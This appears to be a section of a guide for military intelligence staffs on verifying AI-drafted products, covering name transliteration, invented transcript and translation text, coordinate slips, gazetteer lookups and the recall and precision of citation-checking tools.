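Transliteration, the rewriting of a name in another alphabet, has no single standard. The Ukrainian general Олександр Сирський appears in English as Syrskyi, Syrskyy and Syrsky, and his first name as Oleksandr or, from the Russian, Aleksandr. A search for one spelling may miss reports that use another. The model may also treat two spellings as two officers and add a nonexistent general to the enemy's command.

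The opposite error merges two people into one. "Li Wei" can stand for 李伟 or 李薇, among many other Chinese names, because the Latin spelling drops the characters and tones. If one Li Wei commands a radar battalion and another wrote a paper on radar, a model can credit the paper to the commander. Every sentence in the resulting biography may still have a genuine source. A staff can prevent this by identifying each person by the combination of name in the original script, rank, post and date.

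Units also change commanders. Syrskyi replaced Valerii Zaluzhnyi as Ukraine's commander-in-chief in February 2024, and a model whose training text ends before then will name Zaluzhnyi unless a document corrects it. That change was front-page news, but a battalion commander's replacement may appear only in a local paper or an intercepted call, so any statement of who commands a unit needs an "as of" date.

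Asking a model to confirm its own answer is a poor check. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases but, given the parent, could name the celebrity in only 33%. GPT-4 is an old model, but the warning still applies to anyone who checks "Colonel X commands the 41st" by asking the model who commands the 41st. The model may fail to confirm the claim only because the question is reversed, and if it does confirm the claim, it may be repeating its first guess.

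### Words that nobody spoke

Quotations deserve a separate check for invention. Readers treat a person's words as direct evidence of intent, and even a reviewer who knows the order of battle thoroughly cannot tell from memory whether an enemy captain made a particular statement.

Transcription software can add statements that nobody made. Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested OpenAI's transcription model Whisper on more than 13,000 short recordings of interviews, some with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences. Roughly four in ten of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence. In one case, a speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and the transcript included a false statement that he had killed a number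 of people. Inventions were more common in recordings with longer stretches without speech, and rival systems did not invent comparable text.

Whisper writes its transcript token by token, as a language model does, but bases each choice on the audio as well. When the recording is silent or noisy, it falls back on the words that usually come next. Mateusz Barański and colleagues (2025) gave it recordings without any speech, and it kept producing the same stock phrases. Many resembled the ends of online videos, such as "thanks for watching", probably because Whisper learned from subtitles. An analyst can easily spot a phrase like that in an intercept, but not an invented one like "the bridge will be ready".

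Engineers have since reduced the problem. Every layer of Whisper's text-writing half has 20 attention heads, components that decide which earlier material to draw on. Yingzhi Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, switched off one head position at a time across the layers and found that three of the 20 positions accounted for over 75% of the inventions on city noise. Retraining only the heads in those positions cut inventions on recordings without speech by more than 80%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clear speech. A simpler measure is to transcribe only the parts where detection software finds speech, although the software may miss a faint voice.

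The 1% figure comes from a 2023 version of Whisper transcribing interviews recorded indoors. There is no reason to expect the same rate on a jammed radio channel, where the speech is fainter and the speakers use slang and call signs. Even at 1%, a headquarters that transcribes 2,000 short calls a night would have about 20 transcripts with invented text, and a person could not pick them out just by reading.

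Translation adds a second chance for error. Speakers in the field break off mid-sentence, and a model trained to produce fluent text tends to finish the sentence. Some languages also leave out words that English requires. The Russian phrase "уже вышли" means "already left" with a plural subject, which without more context could be "we", "you" or "they". A linguist would write "[unclear who] already left", but a model asked for smooth English usually picks one. Nuno Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) examined more than 100 translation directions and found that invented translations were most common in languages with little available text and in translations out of English, so translating intercepts into English is the less error-prone direction.

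A language model can turn a paraphrase into a quotation. In February 2025 the BBC published a test in which ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news using its articles. Of the quotations that the assistants attributed to those articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in them. In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to partially refund the Australian government for a report whose errors included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Software can easily catch such errors by searching for the quoted words in the cited document, provided it searches the original and not a model's translation.

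### Tracing an invented order-of-battle entry

Suppose the enemy uses Russian, and a model that updates the order of battle proposes this entry: "9th Bridging Regiment, Velna barracks. Commander Lt. Col. A. Marenko. 24 floating-bridge vehicles. Source: resident, 2 March." An analyst can check the entry in six steps.

1. **Hold the entry.** It stays out of the shared database until somebody has finished the check.
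2. **Open the cited report.** Here there is none from a resident on 2 March, so the entry has lost its only support. The unit might still exist, and the check continues with its name as a question.
3. **Match the name to a unit register.** This is a list of enemy units in which each line carries its own source and dates, and which no model can edit. The analyst searches the number and the type separately, because a model may have got only one of them wrong. Suppose the register has a 9th Engineer Battalion, disbanded in 2019, and a 19th Bridging Regiment in another district.
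4. **Search in the original script.** The Russian for a bridging regiment is "понтонно-мостовой полк", literally a pontoon-bridge regiment, so a search for a translation of "bridging" could miss it. The analyst also tries the abbreviation, earlier titles and the five-digit number that Russian forces give a unit besides its ordinary name. "Marenko" needs the same treatment, with Маренко and its likely misspellings.
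5. **Ask somebody who follows the enemy's engineers.** A specialist may know at once that the army has no 9th, or that it raised one last month.
6. **Record the result.** If reporting turns up, the entry cites that reporting and not the model. If nothing does, the analyst deletes the entry and logs the fabrication, so that the next shift does not start again.

Correcting the entry to the 19th Bridging Regiment after the third step would be a mistake, because nobody has reported the 19th at Velna either. Changing that one digit would replace an invented unit with a real unit in an invented location, which is harder to catch because the next reviewer will find the 19th in the register.

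A unit missing from a register may still exist, since armies at war raise new ones. Even when the register lists the unit, the rest of the entry may still be wrong. The place name and grid reference for the barracks need a separate check, and if there had been a resident's report, its source would need a grade.

The full procedure is too slow to use on every name. If a draft contains 60 names and software finds 48 of them in the register, an analyst who spends ten minutes on each of the other 12 needs two hours. The analyst still needs to check whether the cited report names each of the 48 units found in the register, but this is quicker.

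### Tracing an invented intercept

Suppose the morning summary for 12 April quotes an officer of the 41st Tank Battalion: "We have left, and the bridge will be ready by Friday." If he said it, the enemy is moving and will soon have a way across the river. The quotation passed through three programs.

| Stage | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Recording, 11 April | An officer asks for fuel by Friday. Four seconds of static. Then "уже вышли". |
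| Transcript | The request, then "The bridge will be ready", then "уже вышли" |
| Translation | "We need the fuel by Friday. The bridge will be ready. We have already left." |
| Summary | "We have left, and the bridge will be ready by Friday." |

The transcription model replaced static with an invented sentence, and the translation model added "we". The summarising model then attached "by Friday" to the bridge instead of the fuel and put the result in quotation marks. A reviewer who compared the summary only with the translation would notice the moved date and might correct it, but the bridge and the departure would still look well supported.

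The check should therefore start from the recording. The analyst listens to the seconds that the transcript assigns to each sentence, preferably before rereading the text, because it is easy to hear in static what one has just read. If the transcript has no timestamps, the analyst has to play the whole call, which is a good reason to buy a system that keeps them. A second transcription program from a different maker can help the analyst find suspicious passages by showing where the two transcripts differ, but words that appear in both may still not have been spoken.

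Next, a linguist listens to the call while reading the original-language transcript. The linguist should not see the English first, for the same reason. Here the linguist strikes out the sentence about the bridge, marks the static as a gap, and writes "[unclear who] already left". Somebody who knows the unit's habits may add that the phrase usually refers to the fuel trucks, but that comment goes in the passage for judgements.

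The summary can then paraphrase the message and show where the gaps are: "An officer of the 41st asked for fuel by Friday and, after an inaudible passage, mentioned that somebody or something had already left." Only words that a linguist has confirmed should appear in quotation marks, with a note that they are a translation. If the recording no longer exists, the staff cannot confirm the quotation and should report only that it appears in a machine transcript.

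Few headquarters have enough linguists to check every call. A workable rule is to send a linguist the calls whose content would change a plan, starting with any that mention movement, timing or a crossing, and to mark the others as machine-transcribed and unchecked. This rule can miss important calls, because a model can omit the sentence that would have sent a call to the linguist. Checking a small random sample of the remaining calls against the recordings each week would at least let the staff estimate the error rate for its own calls.

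## Checking coordinates and place names

The invented order-of-battle entry put the barracks at Velna, and a fuller entry would also have given a grid reference. An analyst who knows the enemy's army may notice that a regiment does not exist, but almost nobody can spot an error in a six-digit grid reference just by reading it.

### Three ways to write a place

Latitude measures how far a point lies north or south of the equator, and longitude how far it lies east or west of Greenwich, both in degrees. A degree of latitude is about 111 km long everywhere. A degree of longitude is also about 111 km long at the equator, but it shrinks with the cosine of the latitude, to about 93 km at 33 degrees north. Staffs write fractions of a degree either as decimals or as minutes (sixtieths of a degree) and seconds (sixtieths of a minute).

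Ground forces in NATO mostly use the Military Grid Reference System (MGRS), which divides the world into squares. In the reference 18S UJ 234 064, "18S" identifies a zone on the globe and "UJ" identifies a square within it, 100 km on each side. The first half of the digits gives the easting, the distance from the square's western edge, and the second half gives the northing, the distance from its southern edge. Each extra pair of digits makes the reference ten times more precise.

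The third form is a name. The table shows how the Washington Monument looks in each.

| Form | Example | What it narrows the place down to |
|---|---|---|
| Decimal degrees, four decimals | 38.8895° N, 77.0353° W | About 11 m north to south, 9 m east to west |
| Degrees, minutes, seconds | 38°53′22″ N, 77°02′07″ W | About 31 m by 24 m |
| MGRS, six digits | 18S UJ 234 064 | A square of 100 m |
| MGRS, ten digits | 18S UJ 23478 06483 | A square of 1 m |
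| Name | Washington Monument | The monument, if there is only one |

The number of digits in a grid reference shows how precisely someone recorded a location, but a ten-digit grid can still be in the wrong valley, and a description as loose as "the woods south of Velna" can be correct.

### Why models get places wrong

Many models write numbers in tokens of one to three digits. After "33.", both "41" and "14" are ordinary continuations. If the report containing the coordinates is in the prompt, the model usually copies the right digits, because the prompt makes them much more likely. If the report is not in the prompt, the model produces digits that look right for the region. Wrong digits are often harder to notice than misspelt words, because nearly any string of digits is a valid location somewhere.

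Converting between systems adds a calculation. MGRS rests on the Universal Transverse Mercator projection (UTM), which cuts the globe into 60 strips, each six degrees of longitude wide. Finding the strip is easy:

$$\text{zone}=\left\lfloor\frac{\lambda+180}{6}\right\rfloor+1$$

Here λ is the longitude, negative west of Greenwich, and the brackets mean rounding down. The Kenyan town of Ngong, at 36.67 degrees east, is therefore in zone 37. Computing the easting and northing inside the zone takes many trigonometric steps, and a model without a calculator may give a plausible result without working through them.

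*GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) shows GPT-4.1 giving the wrong grid coordinates for Ngong. The easting was about 25 km off, and the northing was missing a digit (985,045 instead of 9,850,361), which would put the point in Antarctica. On the simpler projection that web maps use, models usually got the east-west value right, which takes one multiplication. Most of their errors were in the north-south value, which takes a tangent and a logarithm.

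Place names can also be ambiguous. Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026), in *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, built an index from a gazetteer, which is a list of place names with their locations. About one in six of its names (8,745 of 51,249) belonged to more than one place. The index stopped at roughly the county level, and village names probably repeat more often. Variant spellings can make one village look like two, as they can with officers.

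Most document systems search by similar meaning, which does not solve this problem. When Horde-Vo and colleagues asked one embedding model for places in Australia, its top ten results included Austria and the New Zealand city of Nelson. Embedding searches without the gazetteer's hierarchy of countries and provinces often returned places very far from the correct one. Adding the hierarchy helped find the right region but did little to find the exact place. A staff's own search could therefore return a report about the wrong Velna with a high similarity score.

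### What the tests found

Models can locate places roughly but rarely exactly. Truong and colleagues gave 14 models sets of coordinates and asked which city was at each location. On average, the models named the right city 7.3% of the time. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right city 23% of the time and the right country more than 96% of the time. Typical errors replaced a small town with a larger one nearby. For example, GPT-4.1 answered Akure, a state capital in Nigeria, when given the coordinates of Emure-Ekiti. The models did better on North American cities (14.7%) than on Middle Eastern (5%) or South Asian ones (2.6%).

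The same team also tested the reverse, which is closer to what happens in drafting, where the model has a name and must supply numbers. They gave the models a city's name and latitude and asked for the longitude. On average, 8.3% of the answers were within a tenth of a degree, a distance of up to 11 km.

Most of these models date from 2025, and the testers switched their step-by-step reasoning off or kept it low, so the scores could understate what a current system can do. But much newer models did no better in *LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which asked street-level questions about West Lafayette, a small city in Indiana, and counted a coordinate as right if it was within 50 m. Without tools, the models scored from 0.5% to 12%, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring highest. Raising GPT-6 Luna's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 3.1% to 4.3% and more than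 quadrupled the time it took.

With tools that looked up places and measured distances in a map database, GPT-6 Luna scored 99.3%, and models from other companies scored between 92.2% and 100%. This is the best available argument for letting software handle locations, though it comes from 70 questions about one American city. The researchers took the answer key from the same map data that the tools searched, so the test could not detect errors in the map.

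The choice of tools also mattered. GPT-6 Luna had to improvise when it used a rival toolset with no routing tool, and it scored zero on routes. A staff that buys an agent with "mapping" should find out which operations the mapping software performs, because the model may guess at the others.

Repeating a question does not reliably expose these errors. *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025) reports asking models 100 times for the coordinates of one landmark in Innsbruck to six decimal places, which implies an accuracy of about 10 cm. Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers varied by less than 20 m in either direction, but they centred on a point 316 m north of the landmark. An analyst who saw five nearly identical answers would have good reason to trust them, even though all of them were about 300 m off.

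Some errors are much larger. *Coordinates from Context* (2025) reports that models from different families sometimes flipped the sign of a latitude or longitude, which can put a northern point in the southern hemisphere. Larger models and models helped by software that finds place names in text did this less often.

### Distance, direction and the Army's experience

The better models in *GPSBench* calculated the distance between two sets of coordinates almost perfectly, and GPT-5.1 scored 99.9 out of 100. When given only two place names and asked for the direction from one to the other, the models averaged 51.8%. They seem to rely on the relative positions of countries. Models asked to compare Portland, Oregon, with Toronto tended to put Toronto further north, because Canada is north of the United States, although Portland is about 200 km further north. When Truong and colleagues added the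 coordinates to ten such questions, GPT-4.1 answered all ten correctly, up from seven. The sample is tiny, but the remedy is easy to apply. A prompt about direction should contain coordinates copied from a record.

This fits the weakness with geography that Wilcox and Pfaff reported in Donovan. Wilcox and Metcalf say that language models in general lack "real geospatial reasoning". Neither article gives a count of wrong answers, so the benchmarks are better evidence of how common the problem is.

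In the November 2025 war game at the Command and General Staff College, organisers gave the language model a map graphic with a lettered and numbered grid to offset its weakness at picturing the ground, according to Small Wars Journal. Players could then refer to a labelled square. Col. Ryan Bell, whose brigade built chatbots for each of its staff sections, did not use them at all to develop courses of action because language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space", he told reporters, according to Breaking Defense.

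### Locating photographs

Models are surprisingly good at guessing where a photograph was taken, so staffs are likely to ask them. In *From Pixels to Places* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median error of 4.2 km on one set of images and named the right country for 92.4% of them. *GeoAgent* (2026) reports a median error of 5 km for Gemini 3.0 Flash on street views, against 688 km for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 996 km for the human comparison group. Given the size of their error, the people in that group were probably not trained image analysts, so the result does not show that a model would beat one.

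Gemini's mean error in *GeoAgent* was above 900 km, which means that a minority of its answers were thousands of kilometres out. The median does not reflect how large these errors were, and readers cannot tell from it which answers were wrong. *Where on Earth?* (2025) tested 13 models that could also search the web, and the best averaged 56.32%.

A visible place name may not be enough to locate an image. *DisasterTD* (2026) describes a system for locating disaster images that contain place names. When the only name was ambiguous, such as a restaurant chain's, the system located the image correctly 29.69% of the time, and within 50 m only 10.01% of the time. With two or more ambiguous names, the first figure rose only to 31.6%. The system was still useful for narrowing a search because its list of candidates usually included the true location.

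*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (2025) reports that every language model tested located 43 old land grants from their written descriptions more accurately than a human analyst with mapping software. Locating a place from a vague old description requires weighing many weak hints, and models have learned a great many of them. The results are still less precise than surveyed points. Similarly, a model's guess at where a photograph of tanks under trees was taken can help an analyst choose which satellite image to open, but it belongs in the draft only as a judgement with a named author.

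### How far a slip moves a point

Planning staff can work out in their heads how far off a wrong coordinate is. Each degree of latitude is about 111 km, and each degree of longitude is that distance multiplied by the cosine of the latitude. In a six-digit grid reference, each unit of easting or northing is 100 m.

| Slip | Written as | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude 33.41° N, two digits swapped | 33.14° N | 0.27 × 111 = 30 km |
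| The same swap in a longitude, at 33° N | 0.27° too far west | 0.27 × 93 = 25 km |
| 33°41′ N, minutes taken for decimals | 33.41° N | 0.273 × 111 = 30 km |
| Easting 274, first two digits swapped | 724 | 450 × 100 m = 45 km |
| Easting 274, last two digits swapped | 247 | 27 × 100 m = 2.7 km |
| Grid 274 618, halves exchanged | 618 274 | 34.4 km east and 34.4 km south, or 49 km |
| Four-digit grid 27 61, padded with zeros | 270 610 | Up to 1.4 km |
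| 2°24′ N, 42°58′ E, letters exchanged | 2°24′ E, 42°58′ N | About 6,000 km |

The last slip, another of GPT-4.1's errors in *GPSBench*, moves a town in Somalia to southern France, and anyone who looks at a map will notice. The slips of 2 to 50 km are more dangerous because they usually leave the point in the same country, on similar ground, where an enemy unit could plausibly be.

A grid reference padded with zeros is easy to overlook because the original digits are unchanged. If a patrol reports a four-digit grid reference, which identifies a one-kilometre square, and the model adds two zeros to fill a six-digit template, the reader will believe that someone fixed the position to within 100 m.

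### The order of checks

Suppose a draft says, "Twelve tanks at 724 618, in the woods south of Velna (Report 2)." The drone's record gives 274 618.

Every coordinate in the product should be copied from the source record, never from a model's prose. The easiest check, which should come first, is for software to extract each grid from the draft and search for the identical string in the cited report. This would reject 724 618 and any grid padded with extra zeros, but it would accept a real grid that belongs to something else. A drone report, for example, often gives the aircraft's own position as well as the position of what it saw. If the draft uses the aircraft's position by mistake, the grid still matches the record exactly. The check also misses any error the operator made in the report.

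The safest design for an agent is one in which the model never handles a coordinate's digits. In the toolset that Choudhary and colleagues built, the software gives each place an identifier, and the model passes that identifier from one tool to the next. The coordinate then goes from the database to the product without the model rewriting it.

If the product needs coordinates in another format, a dedicated program such as GEOTRANS, distributed by the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, should convert them. This prevents arithmetic errors, but the program will still convert a wrong grid. It also needs the correct datum, the model of the Earth's shape that the coordinates are based on. Soviet-era maps use a different datum from GPS, and confusing the two moves a point by roughly a hundred metres. Soviet grids also put the northing first. The result should be as precise as the original,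 so a 100 m grid should not come out with six decimal places.

Next, the analyst looks up the place name in an official gazetteer, such as the agency's Geographic Names Server, which covers places outside the United States and lists variant spellings. The analyst should check every place with that name, not just the first result, and record the chosen entry's identifier and district. This catches invented villages and many cases where one village is mistaken for another, but it can't confirm real places that are too small or too recently renamed to be listed.

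A gazetteer also reduces a town to one point, but people may use the town's name for places around it. *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records* (2026) describes plant and animal specimens from New Zealand whose labels said "near Rockdale" but whose coordinates were far from the officially listed Rockdale. A resident who says "at Velna" may mean a farm 6 km outside the town.

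Then somebody plots the coordinate from the record on a map. A point in the sea or across the wrong border is obvious, but a point 300 m off in the middle of a large wood looks the same as the right one.

Plotting a coordinate is most useful when the point is compared with the surrounding text. The draft puts the tanks in the woods south of Velna, but 724 618 is 45 km to the east, so this check would catch the error even if nobody had compared the grid with the record. The check is worthless if the grid came from the place name, because an agent that looks up Velna and writes down the town's coordinates will always produce a point that matches the name.

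Finally, software calculates how fast the unit would have had to travel from its last reported position. If a patrol saw the tanks at 274 618 an hour earlier, 45 km is too far for them to have gone, so one of the records contains an error. If the last report is a day old, 45 km is an ordinary road march and the check passes. The check misses the 2.7 km error in either case. It can also fail because the older position is wrong, so the analyst should then recheck both records.

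| Check | What it still lets through |
|---|---|
| Copy from the source record | The operator's own error, or a genuine grid for something else in the report |
| Convert with a dedicated tool | A wrong input, or the wrong datum |
| Look up the name | Unlisted places, loose use of a name, the wrong one of two namesakes |
| Plot the point | Small errors on uniform ground |
| Compare with the named feature | Any error in the name, if the grid came from the name |
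| Measure from the last position | Small errors, and large ones after a long gap |

The hardest error to catch is a precise and valid grid for the wrong place. Suppose there are two towns called Velna, 60 km apart, each with a river and woods to the south. A resident's report of thirty tanks names Velna but gives no grid. An agent looks up the name, takes the first entry and writes a ten-digit reference into the draft. The town exists, the conversion is exact, and the point plots on a place labelled Velna. The last drone sighting was a day earlier, so the tanks could have moved 60 km. Only the first check flags the reference, because the number is not in the resident's report, and a busy reviewer may accept the explanation that it came from the official gazetteer.

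Choudhary and colleagues saw a small version of this. GPT-6 Luna had working map tools and was asked for a direction from a Starbucks next to a Chipotle. Twice it chose the wrong Starbucks and then computed an accurate direction from there.

A staff can make such errors easier to find by noting beside each coordinate whether it was read from a sensor, given by a person, looked up from a name, or estimated from a photograph. A looked-up grid should also have no more digits than the name justifies, which for "Velna" means a square of a kilometre or more. An analyst who sees "looked up from a name" knows to check which Velna the resident meant, and can use the resident's mention of a sawmill to do so. If only one of the two towns has a sawmill, it is probably the right one. If both do, the collector who spoke to the resident has to say which Velna it was.

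## Testing every citation before release

Staffs can compare a coordinate with the record it came from, and they can do the same with any other statement that carries a citation. For each one, a checker asks four questions in this order:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it contain the words or figures that the draft takes from it?
3. Does it support the claim?
4. Is it the latest version?

Asking the questions in this order saves work. Looking up a report number takes seconds, while judging whether the report supports a claim can take minutes and is pointless if nobody can find the report. The version question comes last because a newer report often does not invalidate the older claim, and a checker can tell whether it does only after establishing what the older report supports. The table applies the questions to four claims about Velna.

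| Claim in the draft | Exists? | Contains the words? | Supports the claim? | Latest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 9th Bridging Regiment has reached Velna (resident, 2 March) | No | | | |
| The tanks are "getting ready to leave" (Report 4) | Yes | Yes | No, the resident said "may be" | |
| The bridge can carry tanks (Report 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, Report 2 shows the centre span down |
| About thirty tanks are in the woods (Report 4) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

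The last claim passes, although a drone counted only twelve tanks in those woods a day earlier.

The test covers only statements with citations, so the staff also needs a rule that every factual sentence must have a citation. Software can easily list the sentences that break this rule.

### How software answers the questions

A program checks whether a source exists by searching the message database for a record that matches the citation's details, such as the report number, originator and date. Civilian tools do the same with published papers. Fortune (2026) describes a checker from GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text. It searches the web and academic databases for a reference's authors, title, publisher and link, and flags the reference if it finds no match or only a partial one. When GPTZero checked papers from NeurIPS, a large AI conference, an employee verified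 every flag by hand.

The program should check every detail of a citation, because invented references often contain real parts. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* summarises a study of 100 fabricated references in NeurIPS papers. Of these, 66 were wholly invented, 27 altered some details of a real paper, and four were cases of identifier hijacking, in which a real identifier is attached to a false reference. A program that checked only whether an identifier, such as a report number, exists would pass those four.

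A failed search does not prove that a source is invented. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) matched 95.1% of references by title in its first pass. Even before chatbots existed, some references went unmatched because of formatting faults or gaps in the databases. In a headquarters, the missing report may be a liaison officer's phone call or a message on another network. The checker therefore needs an "unresolved" verdict, which *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) found missing from earlier tools. Its own system, CiteTracer, sorted 2,450 references into real, potentially false and hallucinated with 97.55% accuracy. The same team built the system and the test, and made the false references by altering genuine ones, so the errors that models make in practice could be harder to sort.

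String matching, the same search that checks grid references, can check whether quoted words appear in the cited source. The program first evens out spacing and punctuation, and it can check times and unit numbers as well as quotations. A strict search gives false alarms when a scanner has misread a letter. A search that tolerates a few wrong characters avoids these, but it would also accept "the bridge can carry tanks" as a match for "the bridge can't carry tanks". Either search can be misled by a very short quotation. "Getting ready to leave" appears word for word in Report 4, and the match would succeed even if the full sentence means something else, so a staff should have the program compare whole sentences.

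Whether a source supports a claim is a matter of meaning, so software usually gives this question to a second language model. It first splits the draft into single claims, because a report can support half a sentence. "The 41st's twelve tanks are in the woods and will refuel by Friday" contains three:

- Twelve tanks are in the woods. Report 2 supports this.
- The tanks belong to the 41st. No report supports this.
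- The 41st will refuel by Friday. Report 3 shows only that an officer asked for fuel by then.

The second model compares each claim with the cited passage and labels the passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. HemingwAI, which Adams and Banerjee described in the proceedings of the Naval Postgraduate School's 2026 acquisition research symposium, works this way. It breaks each claim into a subject, a relation and an object, fetches reference passages, and colours the draft according to the verdicts. In a live demonstration with Army manuals, a model expanded PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement". HemingwAI marked this as a contradiction and linked to the paragraph with the correct term, Priority Intelligence Requirements.

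The system also gives each answer a "confidence score", which is the share of its claims that the software could match to a source. In one example it matched 18 of 22 claims and displayed 81.8%. A commander might misread that as an 82% chance that the answer is right, when the four unmatched claims could include the place and time of an attack. The links are probably more useful than the score. Test users wanted them to lead to the exact page because each manual runs to several hundred pages.

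The second model also needs access to the full source. In tests on MisCiteBench, a 2026 collection of 6,350 expert-validated wrong citations, models were near-perfect checkers when they could open the cited paper, but their accuracy fell to between 66% and 80% when it was behind a paywall. Classification can also block access, so a checker on the secret network cannot properly test a claim whose source is on the top-secret network.

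To check whether a cited document is still current, a program looks it up in a register of which documents have replaced which. This works well for publications with editions. The US Army issued its operations manual, FM 3-0, in October 2022 and again in March 2025, so the program can flag any citation of the 2022 edition. Field reports have no editions, so a person still has to mark them as superseded, although the program can help by searching for newer reports that name the same place, such as a bridge.

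If a claim has no document behind it, software can put the same question to the model several times and compare the answers. A model that is guessing tends to give different answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Nature*, turned this into a measure called semantic entropy. The software groups answers that mean the same thing and computes

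$$H=-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. If ten answers to "Who commands the 41st?" all give one name, *H* is 0. If four give one name, three another, two a third and one a fourth, *H* is 1.28, and ten different names give 2.30. A high value is a good reason to distrust the claim. A low value proves less, as Gemini's consistent answers about the landmark in Innsbruck showed. Comparing answers also does nothing about an outdated report, since a model that reads the same old report ten times will probably answer the same way each time.

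### Misses and false alarms

Recall and precision measure how good a checker is. Recall is the share of false claims that it flags, and precision is the share of its flagged claims that are false.

Suppose a draft contains 200 claims, of which 8 are false. The checker catches 80% of false claims (its recall) and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. On average it flags 6.4 false claims and 19.2 true ones, so its precision is only 25%, and three out of four claims it sends to a reviewer will be true.

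The chance that the checker catches all eight false claims is 0.8 multiplied by itself eight times, or about 17%. At least one false claim therefore gets through 83% of the time. In general, if a checker misses each false claim with probability *m* and the draft contains *n* of them,

$$P(\text{at least one gets through})=1-(1-m)^n$$

Adding a second check that also misses 20% of false claims, with errors independent of the first's, reduces *m* to 0.04 (20% of 20%) and the chance that at least one false claim survives to 28%. It also raises more false alarms. If the staff reviews everything that either check flags, the list grows from about 26 claims to about 44. At five minutes each, the review takes nearly four hours instead of a little over two.

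Running the same model again helps less, because it tends to miss the same false claims. If the second run caught only a quarter of those the first had missed, at least one would still get through 73% of the time. Buying the second checker from another company may also help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

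Checks of different kinds are more likely to be independent. An exact search for the quoted words fails for different reasons than a model judging meaning, and a person who opens the report can notice things that both miss. The arithmetic above also assumes that every false claim is equally easy to catch and that the reviewer judges each flag correctly. A checker may flag every wrong unit number and miss every dropped "probably". A staff can test for this by altering some claims in an old, verified product and recording which alterations the checker flags.

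### Detector results from 2025 and 2026

Buyers have had little information for judging reference checkers. *CiteAudit* (2026), which introduces a public benchmark for these tools, reports that most are proprietary and that their makers published neither their methods nor a standard test. Two other studies from 2026 show how much the tools vary.

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five tools on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

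| Tool | Recall | Precision | True references flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 47% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 51% | 39% |
| HalRef | 73% | 31% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 47% | 28% |

HalRef's precision was no better than the 32% that flagging all 104 references would have achieved. Many of the errors occurred before the search, when the tools extracted references from PDF files incorrectly. Staffs can avoid this problem if their drafting system stores each citation as a report number instead of free text.

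*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a larger benchmark of 2,526 references with 14 kinds of error. More than half of the references are false, so precision is higher than it would be in a real document. The last column below therefore gives precision recalculated for a document with 4% false references, as in the worked example.

| Checker | Recall | True references flagged | Precision if 4% are false |
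|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the paper's identifier only | 22% | 4% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 48% | 5% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 92% | 16% | 19% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 84% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91% | 70% | 5% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 53% |

Database search raised both GPT-5.1's recall and its false alarms, because the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match. Most of the models also flagged too many genuine papers published after their training ended. That is a bad sign for any staff that wants a model to judge reports from memory, since every report the staff files is newer than the model's training text.

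The last row shows a better arrangement. bibtex-updater, an ordinary program that applies fixed rules to database records, could not resolve 14% of the references. It caught 82% of the false references when Kim and colleagues counted the unresolved ones as genuine, and 99% when they left them out, so most of its misses were references it could not resolve. Passing only the unresolved references to a language model kept recall at 99% with few false alarms. Kim and colleagues wrote bibtex-updater while developing the benchmark, so they treat its results as an upper limit and leave it out of their ranking. Even so, it seems right that a staff should never count an unresolved reference as verified.

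Their benchmark covers only the details of references, and checking whether a source supports a claim is harder. LettuceDetect (Kovács and Recski, 2025), a small model trained to find unsupported passages in answers drafted from documents, had precision and recall close to 80% on a widely used test. On FaithBench, a 2025 collection of summaries chosen because popular detectors had disagreed about them, the best detectors were right only about half the time. The choice of hard cases explains much of that result, but a hedge dropped from an intelligence summary is probably closer to those cases than to easy ones.

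HemingwAI's published results are weak evidence of how it would perform in a headquarters. Adams and Banerjee tested it on random sets of 100 items from HaluBench, a collection of about 15,000 question-answer pairs labeled for hallucinations. They report an improvement of 11% to 21% over Llama 3.2, an open model from 2024, at deciding whether an answer was hallucinated. An accuracy figure based on 100 items has a margin of error of eight to ten points, although the gain held across their runs. HemingwAI had the reference passages in its database, while the paper describes Llama as judging the question and answer, so some of the gain may come from having the evidence. The reported figure combines misses and false alarms, so a buyer cannot use it to work out how many flags an analyst would have to review.

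The HemingwAI paper's six authors all work or have interned at ASRC Federal, the contractor that develops HemingwAI, and the experts who tested it on Army manuals also came from the firm. The finding that HemingwAI reduces analysts' review burden rests on those experts' opinions. An outside test with known false claims would be much stronger evidence.

### Official reports with invented references

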